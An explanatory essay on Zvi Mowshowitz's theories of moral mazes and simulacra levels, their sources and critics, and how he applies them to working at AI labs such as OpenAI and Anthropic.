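# Moral mazes and simulacra levels in Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of AI labs

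## How to recognise a moral maze

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, has been a professional trader, a competitive game player and designer, and a start-up founder. Reflecting that varied career, the blog has covered games, rationality and the Covid pandemic. By December 2023, when Spencer Greenberg interviewed him for Clearer Thinking's *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023), it focused on long weekly updates on artificial intelligence. Two ideas he developed earlier, simulacra levels and moral mazes, still shape how he reads organisations. Simulacra levels classify statements by their main purpose. A moral maze is an organisation that pushes its members, especially its middle managers, to put getting ahead inside it before everything else.

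### Jackall's managers

The term comes from the sociologist Robert Jackall, who spent part of the 1980s among the managers of a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm. He wanted to know how bureaucracy shapes the moral sense of the people inside it, and published his findings, based on extensive interviews, as *Moral Mazes* (1988). Jackall (2009) recalls in *Moral Mazes Redux* that he also gathered material at 36 companies that eventually refused him full access, and studied 18 whistleblowers in 13 large organisations.

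A former vice-president told Jackall that doing right at the office meant doing "what the guy above you wants from you", regardless of what was right at home or in church. The Daily Omnivore's *Moral Mazes* (2013) lists some of the rules Jackall drew from such conversations: never go around your boss, tell him what he wants to hear (even if he claims to want dissent), drop whatever he wants dropped, and anticipate what he wants.

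Sensible people live like this mostly because nobody tracks who deserves credit or blame. Jackall said in an interview (Laroche and Jackall, 2006) that big corporations have no system "whatsoever" for tracking either, so both fall on whoever happens to be nearby. Bosses also want quick results, and one manager told him, "Our horizon is today's lunch." An ambitious manager can therefore outrun their mistakes, as Jackall puts it, by skimping on maintenance, posting good numbers and moving up before the equipment fails, which leaves a successor to explain the failure.

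Superiors can get the solution they want without having to learn what harm it involves. In the book, Jackall describes a boss who asks a subordinate for his best thinking, tells him he can do better, and keeps sending him away until the subordinate has worked out every detail of the solution the boss had in mind from the start.

Jackall found that a manager's fate depends on how other people interpret his performance, because there is no reliable record of who did what. Managers learn to look interchangeable with their peers. The extracts in alper's *Moral Mazes by Robert Jackall* include the complaints that could ruin a career, among them "persistence in getting to the right answers", and a warning that colleagues regard strong convictions of any sort as suspect. A manager who won the struggle for the top almost always chose people he had risen with, and others would say he felt comfortable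 with them.

Fieldwork like this shows how managers reason better than it shows how many of them reason that way. Jackall could study only companies that let him in. All three of his main sites were, by his own description, hierarchies held together by close personal ties, so he had no flat company to compare them with and could not test whether extra tiers of management make the behaviour worse. He acknowledged much of this. In the 2006 interview he called it an open question whether decentralised firms work the same way, though he guessed from conversations that personal ties might matter even more there. He also said there was little data on women managers in large industrial firms. His 2009 essay extends the argument to the financial crisis, university presidents and big-city mayors, but there he relies on commentary on public events rather than comparable fieldwork.

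### How a company turns into a maze

Between December 2019 and February 2020, Mowshowitz published *Immoral Mazes*, a series of 17 posts on what creates the world Jackall described and what might stop it.

In a company with two layers of hierarchy, the owner soon finds out whether customers pay, and the workers find out whether the machine runs. Both deal with the object level, meaning the actual work and its physical results rather than how people present them. If the company adds managers between the two, and then managers over those managers, it will employ people who deal directly with neither the customers nor the machine and know about both only from what colleagues tell them.

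It is very hard to tell whether a manager of managers did well, so his evaluation depends on what others are willing to say about him, and his success depends on alliances. Above a certain rank, everyone also assumes that everyone else is about equally good at managing, so candidates have to distinguish themselves by their dedication, and there are many more candidates than posts. Mowshowitz calls this "super-perfect competition". In perfect competition as economists define it, participants at least break even, because anyone who is losing can leave. A middle manager whose contacts and inside knowledge are of little use elsewhere can't easily leave, so he puts in everything he has and will probably lose anyway.

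An ambitious manager looks for allies who will support him in return, which means people who also put advancement first. They look for the same in him, so these alliances can form without anyone conspiring. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Mowshowitz gives a deliberately circular description of the group that takes over, as people devoted to the success of the people who are devoted to the success of that group.

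Any other loyalty then counts against a person. Someone who cares about his family, his religion or the quality of the product has a reason to let an ally down. Colleagues watch for this, and Mowshowitz thinks people are much better at detecting such loyalties than at hiding them, so the surest way to avoid suspicion is to stop caring. According to the theory, managers start by acting as if only advancement mattered, then come to believe it and see the belief as a virtue.

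Once people like that run a department, they fill it with others like them. Undoing this usually takes a bold leader who gets rid of many staff. More often, the organisation gets steadily worse at its work until it fails and a younger one replaces it.

A reader pointed out at the time that this story doesn't explain why managers who are good at their jobs, and who would gain from honest measurement, don't win. A partial answer, under the model, is that they can win, but only by fighting hard and indefinitely, while careerists reward one another out of habit. That's plausible, but it depends on how much effort each side needs, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

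Another reader thought Mowshowitz had it backwards, because competition ought to kill mazes. The reader argued that restaurants mostly aren't mazes because a restaurant full of schemers closes, and that internal politics flourish where patents or copyright protect a company's profits. Mowshowitz replied that he had never proposed less competition between companies. He blames competition for promotion inside an organisation, and on his own account outside competition eventually destroys mazes. The two therefore disagreed less than it seemed, mainly over how much protection from competition large organisations have. Mowshowitz thinks they have a great deal, because governments treat them as too big to fail and incumbents help to shape the rules that bind their rivals.

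Mowshowitz also considers the account unfinished. The series explains mazes by self-interest, but at its end he wrote that self-interest was far from the full explanation. He believed that some people instinctively oppose everything of value, for no gain, but he couldn't find a way to say so without sounding crazy. Two years later he still hadn't written the essay explaining this. The rest of the model can be used without this claim, and probably should be.

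### The factory and the river

In *Motive Ambiguity* (2020), ten months after the series ended, Mowshowitz worked out a nasty consequence of the suspicion of other loyalties. In his example, a middle manager has to improve a factory's output. He can run the plant carelessly, which will probably poison the water supply one day, or spend extra to prevent that. So far this is an ordinary trade-off, which people sometimes get wrong.

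Even when the clean policy costs no more than the dirty one, the manager picks the dirty one. When he comes up for promotion, his superiors will want to know that he will make the quarterly numbers look good and not worry about harm to others. A manager who protected the water might have done it because it was free, or because he cares about water, in which case he could become a problem later. That doubt is the motive ambiguity. Choosing the dirty policy removes the doubt, because he has no other reason to choose it. By the same logic, a manager already known not to care about rivers can safely choose the clean policy.

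When Mowshowitz retold the story to Clearer Thinking in 2023, he placed the offence earlier. He said that just bringing up the river loudly makes colleagues wonder what else the speaker might object to.

People often waste their own money to prove a point, which economists call a costly signal. The factory case is worse because the manager destroys something that belongs to other people. A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where Mowshowitz reposts his essays, agreed that this kind is worrying but complained that the essay mixes it with fairly harmless cases, such as choosing a restaurant that only your spouse likes, and gives no idea how common the worrying kind is. Under *Motive Ambiguity*, a reviewer who signs as DirectedEvolution went further and argued that people should first assume a destructive decision came from a real trade-off, bad luck or incompetence rather than signalling. Incompetence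 is a particular problem for the theory, since a manager who poisons a river to look loyal also looks like he can't run a factory. Another commenter imagined a manager who has misread his bosses, who would much prefer a clean river and don't know what he is trying to prove.

These objections seem right in any single case. An observer who calls a decision motive ambiguity would need to know that the better option cost no more, and that superiors would have held it against the person who chose it. Outsiders seldom know either. It is therefore safer to use the idea to describe a pressure people face than to diagnose someone's motives.

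### Seven questions

Mowshowitz advises people to spot a maze before they join it or do business with it, and he offers seven questions to help. He means them for charities, governments, parties and clubs as much as for companies.

He begins with the number of layers, because each one changes who talks to whom:

- With one layer there is nothing to worry about. With two, the boss deals directly with the people doing the work and answers to nobody else.
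- With three, middle managers appear, but none of them has a boss or a subordinate who is also a middle manager. Every conversation between a superior and a subordinate includes either the head of the organisation or someone who does the work.
- With four, middle managers manage other middle managers. Everyone still deals with somebody at the top or the bottom.
- With five, some people deal with neither.
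- With six, those people deal with each other.

Mowshowitz would be very wary of any organisation with four layers of hierarchy, and at some point above that he would assume it was a maze until shown otherwise. He checked this against his own jobs. Several of his employers added layers while he was there, and each time he could trace more maze-like behaviour to the change, including once when he was running the company himself.

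Mowshowitz notes that at least one of Jackall's corporations had more than twenty ranks, and says he has no idea how anyone could keep such a place sane. Readers doubted that each rank was a separate layer of management, since a company can move a manager up a grade and leave him managing the same people with the same duties. The arithmetic supports their doubt. If every manager had just two direct reports, twenty layers would need 2^20 − 1 people, about 1.05 million, and with four reports each the total would pass 360 billion. Not every branch has to run to full depth, so a smaller firm could contain one very long chain of command, but it's hard to see how it could contain many. The length of the reporting chain is the useful measure, and pay grades are a poor guide to it.

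Even counting the layers of management takes some judgement. For a subsidiary, it isn't obvious whether to stop at its own chief executive or continue up through the parent company. A manager's manager who knows your work and talks to you every week hardly counts as two layers away. Mowshowitz says that investors and regulators sometimes act as an extra layer, but he leaves the reader to work out when.

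His next question is whether people have skin in the game, meaning that they gain or lose by the results of their own decisions. He expects this and the number of layers to provide most of the evidence, because they are largely one problem. An organisation can only reward what somebody can observe, and every added layer makes a person's real contribution harder to observe. Equity can't give many people a large stake either, since there is only 100% of it to hand out. In very large organisations, he argues, successful managers deliberately destroy skin in the game by moving on before the consequences of their decisions catch up with them, as Jackall described. Without skin in the game, an organisation with many layers is almost certainly a maze, while one with few layers can have all sorts of trouble, only some of it maze-like.

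Another sign is whether people have soul in the game, which means caring about the outcome for reasons other than money or blame. Mowshowitz first wrote that mazes eliminate everyone who has it, so anyone whose bosses have it is safe. A reader objected that friends at big hierarchical non-profits were surrounded by people passionate about the cause, but also by office politics and metric-gaming. Mowshowitz conceded that the rule was probably too strong, since passionate people might survive in a maze if they make it look good to outsiders or will do gruelling work for low pay. He still distinguished between the people you work *for* and the people you work *with*. Passion is useful to a maze at the bottom, where people who have it work harder and complain less. An applicant still has to judge whether the passion they see is real.

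The fourth question is how people describe their jobs. It is a bad sign if a manager begins by naming the person he works for. Mowshowitz suspects this test is powerful but says he doesn't know how good it is.

Fifth, do people there believe that some of them are better at the job than others, and does anyone reward excellence? If all managers are assumed to be equally skilled, nobody can have a good reason to depart from standard practice, so every departure invites blame. Sixth, is there slack, meaning spare time, money or freedom? In a maze, holding something back shows that you aren't fully committed. Finally, Mowshowitz tells people to pay attention to what members of the organisation do and how they talk, since years in a maze will show in almost every sentence.

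Mowshowitz says the answers to all seven questions will usually be alarming in a hardened maze. He sets no threshold for mixed cases, which must be most of them. The list may be more useful for judging a change, such as a reorganisation, by asking beforehand which answers it will make worse.

### What he would do about it

Mowshowitz advises individuals to stay out of moral mazes, or to quit if they are already in one. By the time of the Clearer Thinking interview, he had found only two solutions for organisations. The first is to stay small enough, with two layers or at most three, that everybody remains in touch with the object level. The second is to replace failing organisations with new ones. Founders and chief executives who are very careful about whom they hire and promote can keep an organisation from becoming a maze for a while, but they eventually get replaced. He dislikes bail-outs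 because the threat of failure keeps people honest and failure itself makes room for new organisations.

Three layers is a severe limit. If each manager has ten direct reports, two layers hold 11 people, three hold 111 and four hold 1,111. Mowshowitz accepts that a modern economy needs organisations much bigger than that. A reader with more than ten years in middle management defended the job. Suppose the factory wants the product blue because blue is easier to make, marketing wants it red because red sells, and logistics wants it smaller so that it stacks. The machine operator can't settle that, and a chief executive who tries to will have no time for anything else, so somebody in the middle has to. People below may well conclude that the managers have no clue, and from the outside the company could look a lot like a maze.

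### How common are mazes?

Nobody seems to know how to recognise a moral maze. The evidence in the debate comes from Jackall's three firms, Mowshowitz's own jobs, and readers, whose accounts differ. A senior engineer at a growing start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area wrote that he mostly didn't see mazes there, because a start-up that tolerates empty work runs out of money. But he did see people, himself included, presenting worthwhile projects to suit whatever the company measured. An engineer who had worked at one of the very large technology companies reported that some divisions, and even some fifty-person groups, were much worse than others. He suggested judging the two or three layers above one's own job instead of the whole firm.

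Readers also disagreed about whether mazes are becoming more common. One argued that they should be in decline, since the giant conformist corporations of the 1950s have broken up and people now change jobs freely. Others replied that changing jobs helps people escape the consequences of their mistakes, and that companies used to promote managers from the shop floor, where they had done the work themselves. Both arguments are coherent, and the person who started the discussion admitted that he could not tell which effect was larger.

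Many readers told Mowshowitz that their employers should have been mazes by his criteria but weren't. He discounts these reports because people who read long essays about clear thinking tend to avoid or leave mazes, and a manager under full pressure to sacrifice everything has no time for a book-length series of posts. People are also more likely to comment when they think an author is wrong. These sampling problems mean the reports can't settle how common mazes are.

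Mowshowitz thinks that people inside a maze fail to notice it, and that some have already adapted to it. His opinion of several former employers dropped sharply in the months after he left. He may well be right, but this makes any employee's denial compatible with the theory, since an employee who sees no maze might work in a healthy company or might have stopped noticing. Settling this would take evidence that doesn't depend on what insiders perceive, such as reporting lines, or records of who got promoted and what became of the projects they left behind. Mowshowitz asked his readers for numbers and case studies of this sort. He most wanted a case study of Boeing, where managers had ignored a great many written warnings and pressed on with an airliner that crashed.

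## How to tell what a statement is for

Managers in a maze depend on what colleagues tell them, and colleagues have their own reasons for what they say. Mowshowitz's simulacra levels sort statements by those reasons. He also applies them to politicians, health officials and people arguing online.

### From Baudrillard to the lion

The word comes from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, whose *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981) describes four stages in the life of an image. The image begins by reflecting a "profound reality". Later it distorts that reality, then it hides the fact that there is nothing behind it, and finally it has no relation to any reality at all. In a 2023 summary of the levels, Mowshowitz illustrates the stages with courts. A working court reflects justice, a corrupt judge distorts it, a Soviet show trial hides the absence of real courts, and trial by combat does without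 the idea of justice altogether. (The last case is doubtful, since people who settled disputes that way generally thought God would favour whoever was in the right.)

Benjamin Hoffman and Jessica Taylor, two writers in the LessWrong community, turned this into a story about language. People begin by using words to keep a shared map of their surroundings. Then somebody who knows where there is food says there is a lion there, so that he can keep the food. Once enough people do this, listeners stop treating statements as reports and start treating them as calls to move or to take sides. In the end every statement is a move in a game. Hoffman's example was the job title. "Manager" once meant that somebody managed people. Companies then gave out the title as a perk, later a labourer felt better for being called Vice President of Sorting, and eventually nobody expected a title to refer to anything.

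In *Simulacra and Subjectivity* (2020), Hoffman, who posts as Benquo, added that the levels come in pairs. People at level 1 are sincere about the world, and people at level 3 are sincere about their relationships and roles. At levels 2 and 4, people treat those things as objects to manipulate.

An anonymous reader of that post supplied the example that stuck. This is what "There is a lion across the river" means at each level, with a later correction by Mowshowitz to level 4:

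- Level 1: there is a lion across the river.
- Level 2: I don't want you to cross the river, and you won't if you believe there's a lion.
- Level 3: I'm with the popular people, who are too cool to cross.
- Level 4: this feels like the thing to say here. (In the reader's version, a politician had found that opposing "trans-river expansionism" did well in a focus group.)

Mowshowitz mainly changed level 3. Baudrillard's third stage is about covering up an absence, and Mowshowitz thinks this misses that people who talk that way are showing where and with whom they stand. *What is meant by Simulcra Levels?* (Leong, 2020) uses public prayer to explain the difference. In Leong's version of level 3, faith has faded but something still forces people to pray, and they fake the existence of a community of believers. In Mowshowitz's version, people do identify with the group, and they present its slogans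 as literal beliefs. When a reader complained that this reduced level 3 to "what team you're on", Mowshowitz answered that he had meant something broader, including any attempt to raise or lower the status of a thing or a group, and that every simplification loses something.

Mowshowitz made this change before he had read Baudrillard. When a commenter observed that the discussion was based on Taylor's reading of Wikipedia's account of the book, Mowshowitz felt "correctly shamed" and ordered a copy. In *Unifying the Simulacra Definitions* (2020), he kept the four stages but rejected nearly everything else, especially the idea that money and mass production cut people off from reality. He thinks markets connect people to reality, because sellers have to supply what buyers want. A reader replied that Baudrillard believed level 1 had already vanished, so it misreads him to treat that level as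 one people could return to. The reader may be right about Baudrillard, but Mowshowitz's version of the scheme no longer depends on him.

### Three questions

The test for separating level 1 from level 2 is whether the speaker cares if the statement is true. Level 2 speakers usually say true things, because "the truth is the best lie", but people tend to equate level 2 with lying, which Mowshowitz calls the key misunderstanding. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a 2024 podcast interview, the host Rob Wiblin gives the example of a shop assistant who tells a customer that a computer has a fast processor. The claim may well be true, but it is level 2 because the assistant makes it to sell the computer. The motive can also be kind, since somebody who has seen a tiger across the river might shout "lion" because his friends aren't scared enough of tigers.

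A speaker at level 2 expects the listener to take the statement as a fact and act on it, while a speaker at level 3 does not. Wiblin's example of level 3 is a person who says that education is the most important thing without having thought about what that would mean or what the evidence is. They are saying that they're on the side of teachers, so a reply full of statistics would miss the point.

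A false statement can show loyalty better than a true one. Mowshowitz asked Clearer Thinking's listeners to imagine supporters who all declare that their red-haired leader has blue hair. If the leader's hair were blue, they might be saying so just because it was true. The same reasoning applies to the factory manager who pollutes the river to prove himself.

The last test is whether a speaker still loses face when caught talking nonsense. At level 3, a claim has to stay plausible, because the speaker and his side lose face if somebody shows that it's absurd. This gives people a reason to avoid learning the truth, since the easiest way to look as if you don't know something is not to know it. Jackall's boss protects himself in the same way when he gets the solution he wants without hearing what harm it involves. At level 4 nobody loses face, and some people choose obvious nonsense to show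 that they can get others to repeat it.

### Speaking on more than one level

Mowshowitz thinks every statement has effects on all four levels, whether or not the speaker pays attention to them. He invented a cast of characters to show which levels different speakers attend to. The Oracle says what is true, the Trickster says whatever will make people act as he wants, and the Drone repeats his side's slogans. The Lizard follows his instincts towards power. The Politician works on levels 3 and 4 and ignores the facts, while the Pragmatist weighs every level he is aware of and the Nihilist cares about none of them. People take on these roles in particular situations, and few play one all the time.

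The Sage combines levels 1 and 2 by saying only true things that don't have bad consequences. If a Sage believes a pandemic is coming but thinks a warning would do more harm than good, he says nothing. You can believe what he says, but his silence could mean that he doesn't know or that he thinks you are better off not knowing. Wiblin said that much of his own speech is meant to influence people, but that he wouldn't say those things if they were false, and asked which level that was. Mowshowitz replied that this was the Sage's combination, and that combining levels is wise.

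The Lawyer combines levels 1 and 3, and says the true things that make the best case for his side. His facts can still mislead a listener, because he chose which ones to mention. Checking them one by one won't reveal what he left out. Hearing from a Lawyer on the other side helps more.

Speakers who care only about the facts still have to think about how others will hear them. In a village where "there's a lion" has always meant "I'm with the popular people", someone who has just seen a lion will struggle to warn anyone. He can try new wording, but if it works, the popular people will soon use it too.

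### Fauci and the masks

Mowshowitz's best-known example is Anthony Fauci, the immunologist who became the US government's most prominent voice on Covid. Early in the pandemic, as Mowshowitz tells it, Fauci said that masks don't work. At level 1 that would be a claim about masks, but Mowshowitz put it at level 2 and took it to mean that Fauci didn't want people to wear masks yet, because there weren't enough of them.

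On this reading, a listener can't learn from the statement whether masks work, but can infer that Fauci thought the public would be better off without them. Mowshowitz finds this useful because he believes Fauci wants people to be healthy. When Fauci recommended the vaccine, he was saying whatever he thought would get people vaccinated, and a listener could infer that he believed the science favoured vaccination. If Fauci had been speaking at level 3, to show that he stood with the responsible scientists, a listener deciding what to do could have ignored almost everything he said.

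The inference depends on Fauci having spoken at level 2 and on what he wanted, and a reader can't learn either from the statement alone. A reader who thought he was mainly protecting his agency's reputation would draw different conclusions from the same words. Fauci may also have believed at the time that masks did little for the public, in which case he was speaking at level 1 and was mistaken. Mowshowitz acknowledges that different people reacted to Fauci as if he were on each of the four levels.

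Hoffman tried to learn more from the same speaker in *Dr Fauci as Machiavellian Boddhisattva* (2021). He argued that one could learn from what Fauci explicitly said that herd immunity would require vaccinating 80 to 85 percent of the population, and that Fauci adjusts his numbers to make them less surprising. A listener who knows in which direction a speaker adjusts his numbers can correct for it, though only roughly.

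Mowshowitz objects to the practice even though he thinks Fauci meant well. Scientists had a reputation for speaking at level 1, and he thinks Fauci used up trust that others had built.

### Speakers without a plan

Mowshowitz now says that most people at level 4 aren't scheming, and that many no longer know what being selfish would involve. They say what feels right, out of habits that long ago stopped serving any purpose in the physical world. Since these habits don't involve thinking about causes and effects, he believes that people who rely on them too much lose the ability to reason and plan. "Level 4 never has a plan, not really," he told 80,000 Hours. His early definition had the speaker thinking that a statement would be "advantageous", which encouraged readers to see level 4 as a cynical version of level 3 where people fake their allegiances for gain. He later decided that this definition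 made level 4 sound far too logical.

He doesn't apply this consistently. In the same interview he said that Donald Trump's speeches in 2016 sounded like word salad but used "very deliberately chosen" words to set off particular associations, which seems to describe planning. When Wiblin asked whether a cunning person with a firm grip on reality could use level 4 as a tool, Mowshowitz said only that it was very hard. A reader had earlier suggested Steve Jobs and Walt Disney as leaders who could do it, and Mowshowitz agreed that they were "pretty special".

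Mowshowitz's only evidence that level 4 damages people's ability to plan is his own impressions. A reviewer on LessWrong asked what share of the politicians and middle managers who spend most of their time on power games lose this ability, and whether it was closer to 70%, 50% or 10%. Nobody seems to have tried to answer that question.

In the 2023 summary, Mowshowitz also gave a much shorter definition of level 4: "What GPT-4 would say." GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading language model that year. Such models learn by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, which helps explain why he thought of them as choosing words by association. He told Clearer Thinking that this accounted for much of their nonsense and for their ability to pick up on subtle things. He was describing the models of 2023. Newer ones can plan and carry out long tasks, so they no longer fit level 4, which he defines partly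 by the inability to plan.

### What the levels have to do with mazes

Moral mazes and simulacra levels both describe people losing touch with the object level, whether as middle managers in a maze or as speakers at level 4, whose words refer only to other words. One reader connected the two ideas through Mowshowitz's test of how people describe their jobs. A manager who starts with his boss's name is stating his allegiance instead of describing his work.

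Moral mazes and higher simulacra levels also spread in similar ways. Mowshowitz argues that moving to a higher level benefits each person, so a group drifts to higher levels unless something counteracts it. A reader commented on Hoffman's post that people at higher levels tend to beat those at lower ones, but groups whose members stay at low levels with each other beat groups whose members don't. Careerists likewise tend to get ahead inside a maze while hurting its chances against outside competitors. In both accounts, things get worse until reality forces a fresh start.

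In *Mazes Sequence Roundup* (2020), which ends his series on mazes, Mowshowitz wondered whether simulacra levels would have been the better central concept. They apply more widely, to any statement by anyone. But a company can have either problem without the other, so a level 3 statement from a company is weak evidence that the company is a maze. For example, a two-person firm can mislead its customers, and an engineer at the bottom of a twenty-layer company can write an honest report.

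Mowshowitz also thinks society as a whole has moved up the levels, from mostly 1s and 2s to many more 3s and 4s. He offers no measurements of this shift, and it seems very hard to measure.

### Does the scheme hold up?

Readers have had most trouble with levels 3 and 4. One complained that level 3 sometimes means describing your place in a group and sometimes means trying to change it, while level 4 can mean either trying to change it or "just vibing". This reader suggested splitting the two levels into three. Mowshowitz's own examples support the complaint. He used the claim about the leader's blue hair to explain level 3, but everybody knows the claim is false and nobody loses face for making it, so his written definition puts it at level 4.

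Another objection is that the scheme runs two ideas together. One is the gradual decay of a particular symbol, such as a job title. The other is whether a person is talking about the physical world or about social life. Daniel Kokotajlo, a LessWrong contributor, proposed a two-by-two grid that keeps only the second idea:

| | About the truth | About teams |
|---|---|---|
| Said because it fits | Level 1: I think this is true | Level 3: I identify with the team that says this |
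| Said for its effect on you | Level 2: I want you to think I believe this | Level 4: I want you to think I'm on that team |

In *Unifying the Simulacra Definitions*, Mowshowitz replied to the charge of mixing two ideas. He argued that the lion example describes the motive behind a single statement, that Baudrillard's stages describe how people in a whole system interpret statements by default, and that the two go together. In a separate exchange he accepted that a grid is useful, but said that people who treat level 4 as merely lying about level 3 won't be able to predict what people at level 4 do. The grid still seems the better starting point, because it gives level 4 a clear meaning and leaves the loss of the ability to plan as a separate, testable claim.

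Simulacra levels don't solve the problem that nobody can see a speaker's motives. DirectedEvolution wrote under Hoffman's post that this kind of analysis gives "an imprecise and unverifiable reason" for what people say, and rarely helps to predict what they will do next. DirectedEvolution compared it to studying blitz chess, where players under time pressure make moves that merely look sensible. Another commenter reached much the same conclusion as Mowshowitz about the official advice on masks, without using the levels. The commenter said that health agencies didn't trust the public to leave masks for hospitals, and that they gained compliance but lost future trust.

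Mowshowitz's partial answer is to look at behaviour. He suggested that anybody who misleads people about allegiances, or works to change what those allegiances mean, is at least partly on level 4, even if they do it unintentionally. He was about 80% confident that this works. The three questions can also be applied to behaviour. An observer can check whether a speaker says the same thing when it hurts his cause, whether he corrects himself when shown to be wrong, and whether his own side minds when he doesn't. None of this proves a motive, but it's better than guessing from a single remark.

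DirectedEvolution also warned that frames for describing perception can become tools for controlling it. A reader of one of Mowshowitz's early posts on the subject had noticed that people seemed to attribute good motives only to level 1. Mowshowitz has said he gets frustrated when readers take his descriptions as moral judgements, and he accepts that people need some awareness of level 4 to change anything in social life. But in 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that much of rationality consists of rewarding people for level 1 and discouraging the other levels. He also advised listeners to discount statements made on those levels as claims of truth, and suggested that one response to people on social media is to think, "they're playing the loyalty game. I don't care."

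That advice is risky. If somebody repeats a slogan out of loyalty, that is poor evidence that the slogan is true, but it isn't evidence that the slogan is false. The listener still has to check. A listener can also easily put an honest speaker on the wrong level. Somebody who thinks all talk is about coalitions never has to consider whether a claim is true. In a comment that Hoffman published with his essay, Zack M. Davis described how such a person hears "God doesn't exist" as an attempt to weaken the believers and give what they have to the atheists.

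## Judging whether an AI lab has become a maze

Mowshowitz made his clearest link between mazes and AI labs in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Rob Wiblin asked him whether people worried about AI should work at the labs. Many take such jobs for "career capital", meaning skills, contacts and a reputation they hope to use for good later. Mowshowitz replied that the years spent building it change a person. Citing his series on mazes, he said people who join a corporation often aren't the same three years later. But he added some of this might not apply to OpenAI, which was new, moved fast and was "not broken in some of these ways".

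Mowshowitz was warning people about what a career can do to them, and he left open whether any lab was a maze. He doesn't seem to have said since whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta is one. In his later posts, he mostly judges labs on their honesty, governance and care with new models. In *OpenAI #12* (2025), for instance, he rated OpenAI's handling of its releases below Anthropic's but above that of Meta, xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and at times above Google's.

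### Which lab jobs he thinks are acceptable

Mowshowitz told 80,000 Hours that a safety job at a lab is reasonable if the applicant has checked that the lab does real safety work and that this work won't make its models more capable. He thought people could also consider joining Anthropic if they looked into it for themselves and were willing to quit as soon as it asked them to do something bad. He firmly opposed helping to build the next frontier model at OpenAI or DeepMind for the sake of career capital or influence. He estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, do the most dangerous work, and told anyone who shares his view of the risk not to join them.

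Wiblin considered the question open. Some people whose career advice he trusts think it would be insane not to take almost any job at a leading lab. He suggested that a researcher would learn faster there than anywhere else. He also argued that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so someone who works on capabilities for a while and then switches to safety might do more good than harm. Mowshowitz answered that labs hire everyone they can find who is good enough, so a recruit adds to the effort without displacing anybody. He also doubted that somebody who had spent years on capabilities would still want to switch. Wiblin then asked about adding one equally able person to each side. Neither was sure, but Mowshowitz guessed it was a bad trade and Wiblin guessed it was a good one.

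Wiblin also raised the hope that people who worry about AI could change a lab from within, since if they all refuse to work there, only people who don't worry will be left. Mowshowitz said that people who join with this hope usually learn not to be too loud and wait for a moment that never comes, and Wiblin largely agreed.

This sounds like Jackall's managers, who drop whatever the boss wants dropped. Yet Mowshowitz's reasons would apply even in a company with only two layers of hierarchy. Stock options give employees an incentive to change their minds, and they spend every day among enthusiastic colleagues. Equity also gives them skin in the game, which managers in a maze usually lack, but it ties them to the company's value and not to whether AI turns out well.

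Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, went through something similar as a university professor. He admits that for a long time he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. In October 2026, he urged safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies (Bengio 2026, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*). He grants that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He goes further than Mowshowitz, who in 2024 considered some safety jobs acceptable. Bengio has an interest in the matter, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI, and he tells his readers that it needs people like them.

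### Counting the layers

Of the seven questions Mowshowitz uses to spot a maze, the number of layers is the easiest to put figures on. Suppose every manager has seven direct reports:

| Layers | People in the company | People who deal with neither the head nor the line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 | 0 |
| 4 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | 2,801 | 49 |
| 6 | 19,608 | 392 |

With five layers, the 49 people who make up the third layer are cut off from both the chief executive and the line, meaning the people who do the work. Their bosses report to the chief executive, and their subordinates manage the line. Adding a sixth layer also cuts off the 343 people who report to them.

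In late 2023, Anthropic had 300 employees and OpenAI had 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. On these assumptions, Anthropic would have fitted into four layers and OpenAI would have needed five. By June 2026 Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026). That would fill five layers and part of a sixth, with between 49 and 392 people out of touch with both the top and the bottom. Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue was similar, enough to need a seventh layer. Labs that earn this much per employee can therefore stay flatter than older technology companies did.

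As an illustration, if every manager had ten reports, five layers would hold 11,111 people, well over Anthropic's headcount, though real reporting lines differ. An engineer at one very large retail and technology company has described chains of seven to ten people between skilled workers and the top. For Google DeepMind, the number of layers also depends on whether the count includes Alphabet, its parent company.

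The count fits poorly with Mowshowitz's remark about OpenAI. He says he would be very wary of any organisation with four layers, and a company of 770 people needs at least four even if each manager has ten reports. In 2024 he evidently gave more weight to OpenAI's youth. That may be sensible, because careerists need time to find and promote one another, but he doesn't estimate how long this takes. Anthropic has grown so fast that at most 6% of its staff in mid-2026 could have been there in late 2023. Its managers have had little time to form a maze, though some may have brought habits from older companies.

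### The fight over Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The staff backed him, and he was running the company again within days. Altman's allies blamed the firing on people worried about AI safety, who they said had tried to destroy OpenAI. Mowshowitz has always rejected that story. He returned to the subject in 2025, after Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* published a detailed account.

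According to Hagey's reporting, Altman told board member Ilya Sutskever that Tasha McCauley, another member, wanted Helen Toner to leave the board. McCauley had said no such thing. Altman also claimed that OpenAI's joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. He failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Mowshowitz thinks the lie about McCauley was reason enough to fire him.

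The following year, in *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz went through a long *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that added more details. Sutskever had assembled seventy pages of Slack messages to make the case against Altman. After Altman returned, an inquiry focused on possible crimes and never released a report. Altman says the directors who joined afterwards all received oral briefings on it, but a person with direct knowledge of the situation calls this a lie. He also says he was ready to accept his dismissal until others fought it, but his phone records show he spent more than twelve hours a day on calls.

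In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz blames Altman's conduct and never mentions mazes. The theory is about middle managers, and none played a main role in the dispute, which was between a board and a chief executive. Jackall would still have recognized some details. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, complained to the board about Altman's management, and Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she wouldn't share her feedback with the board.

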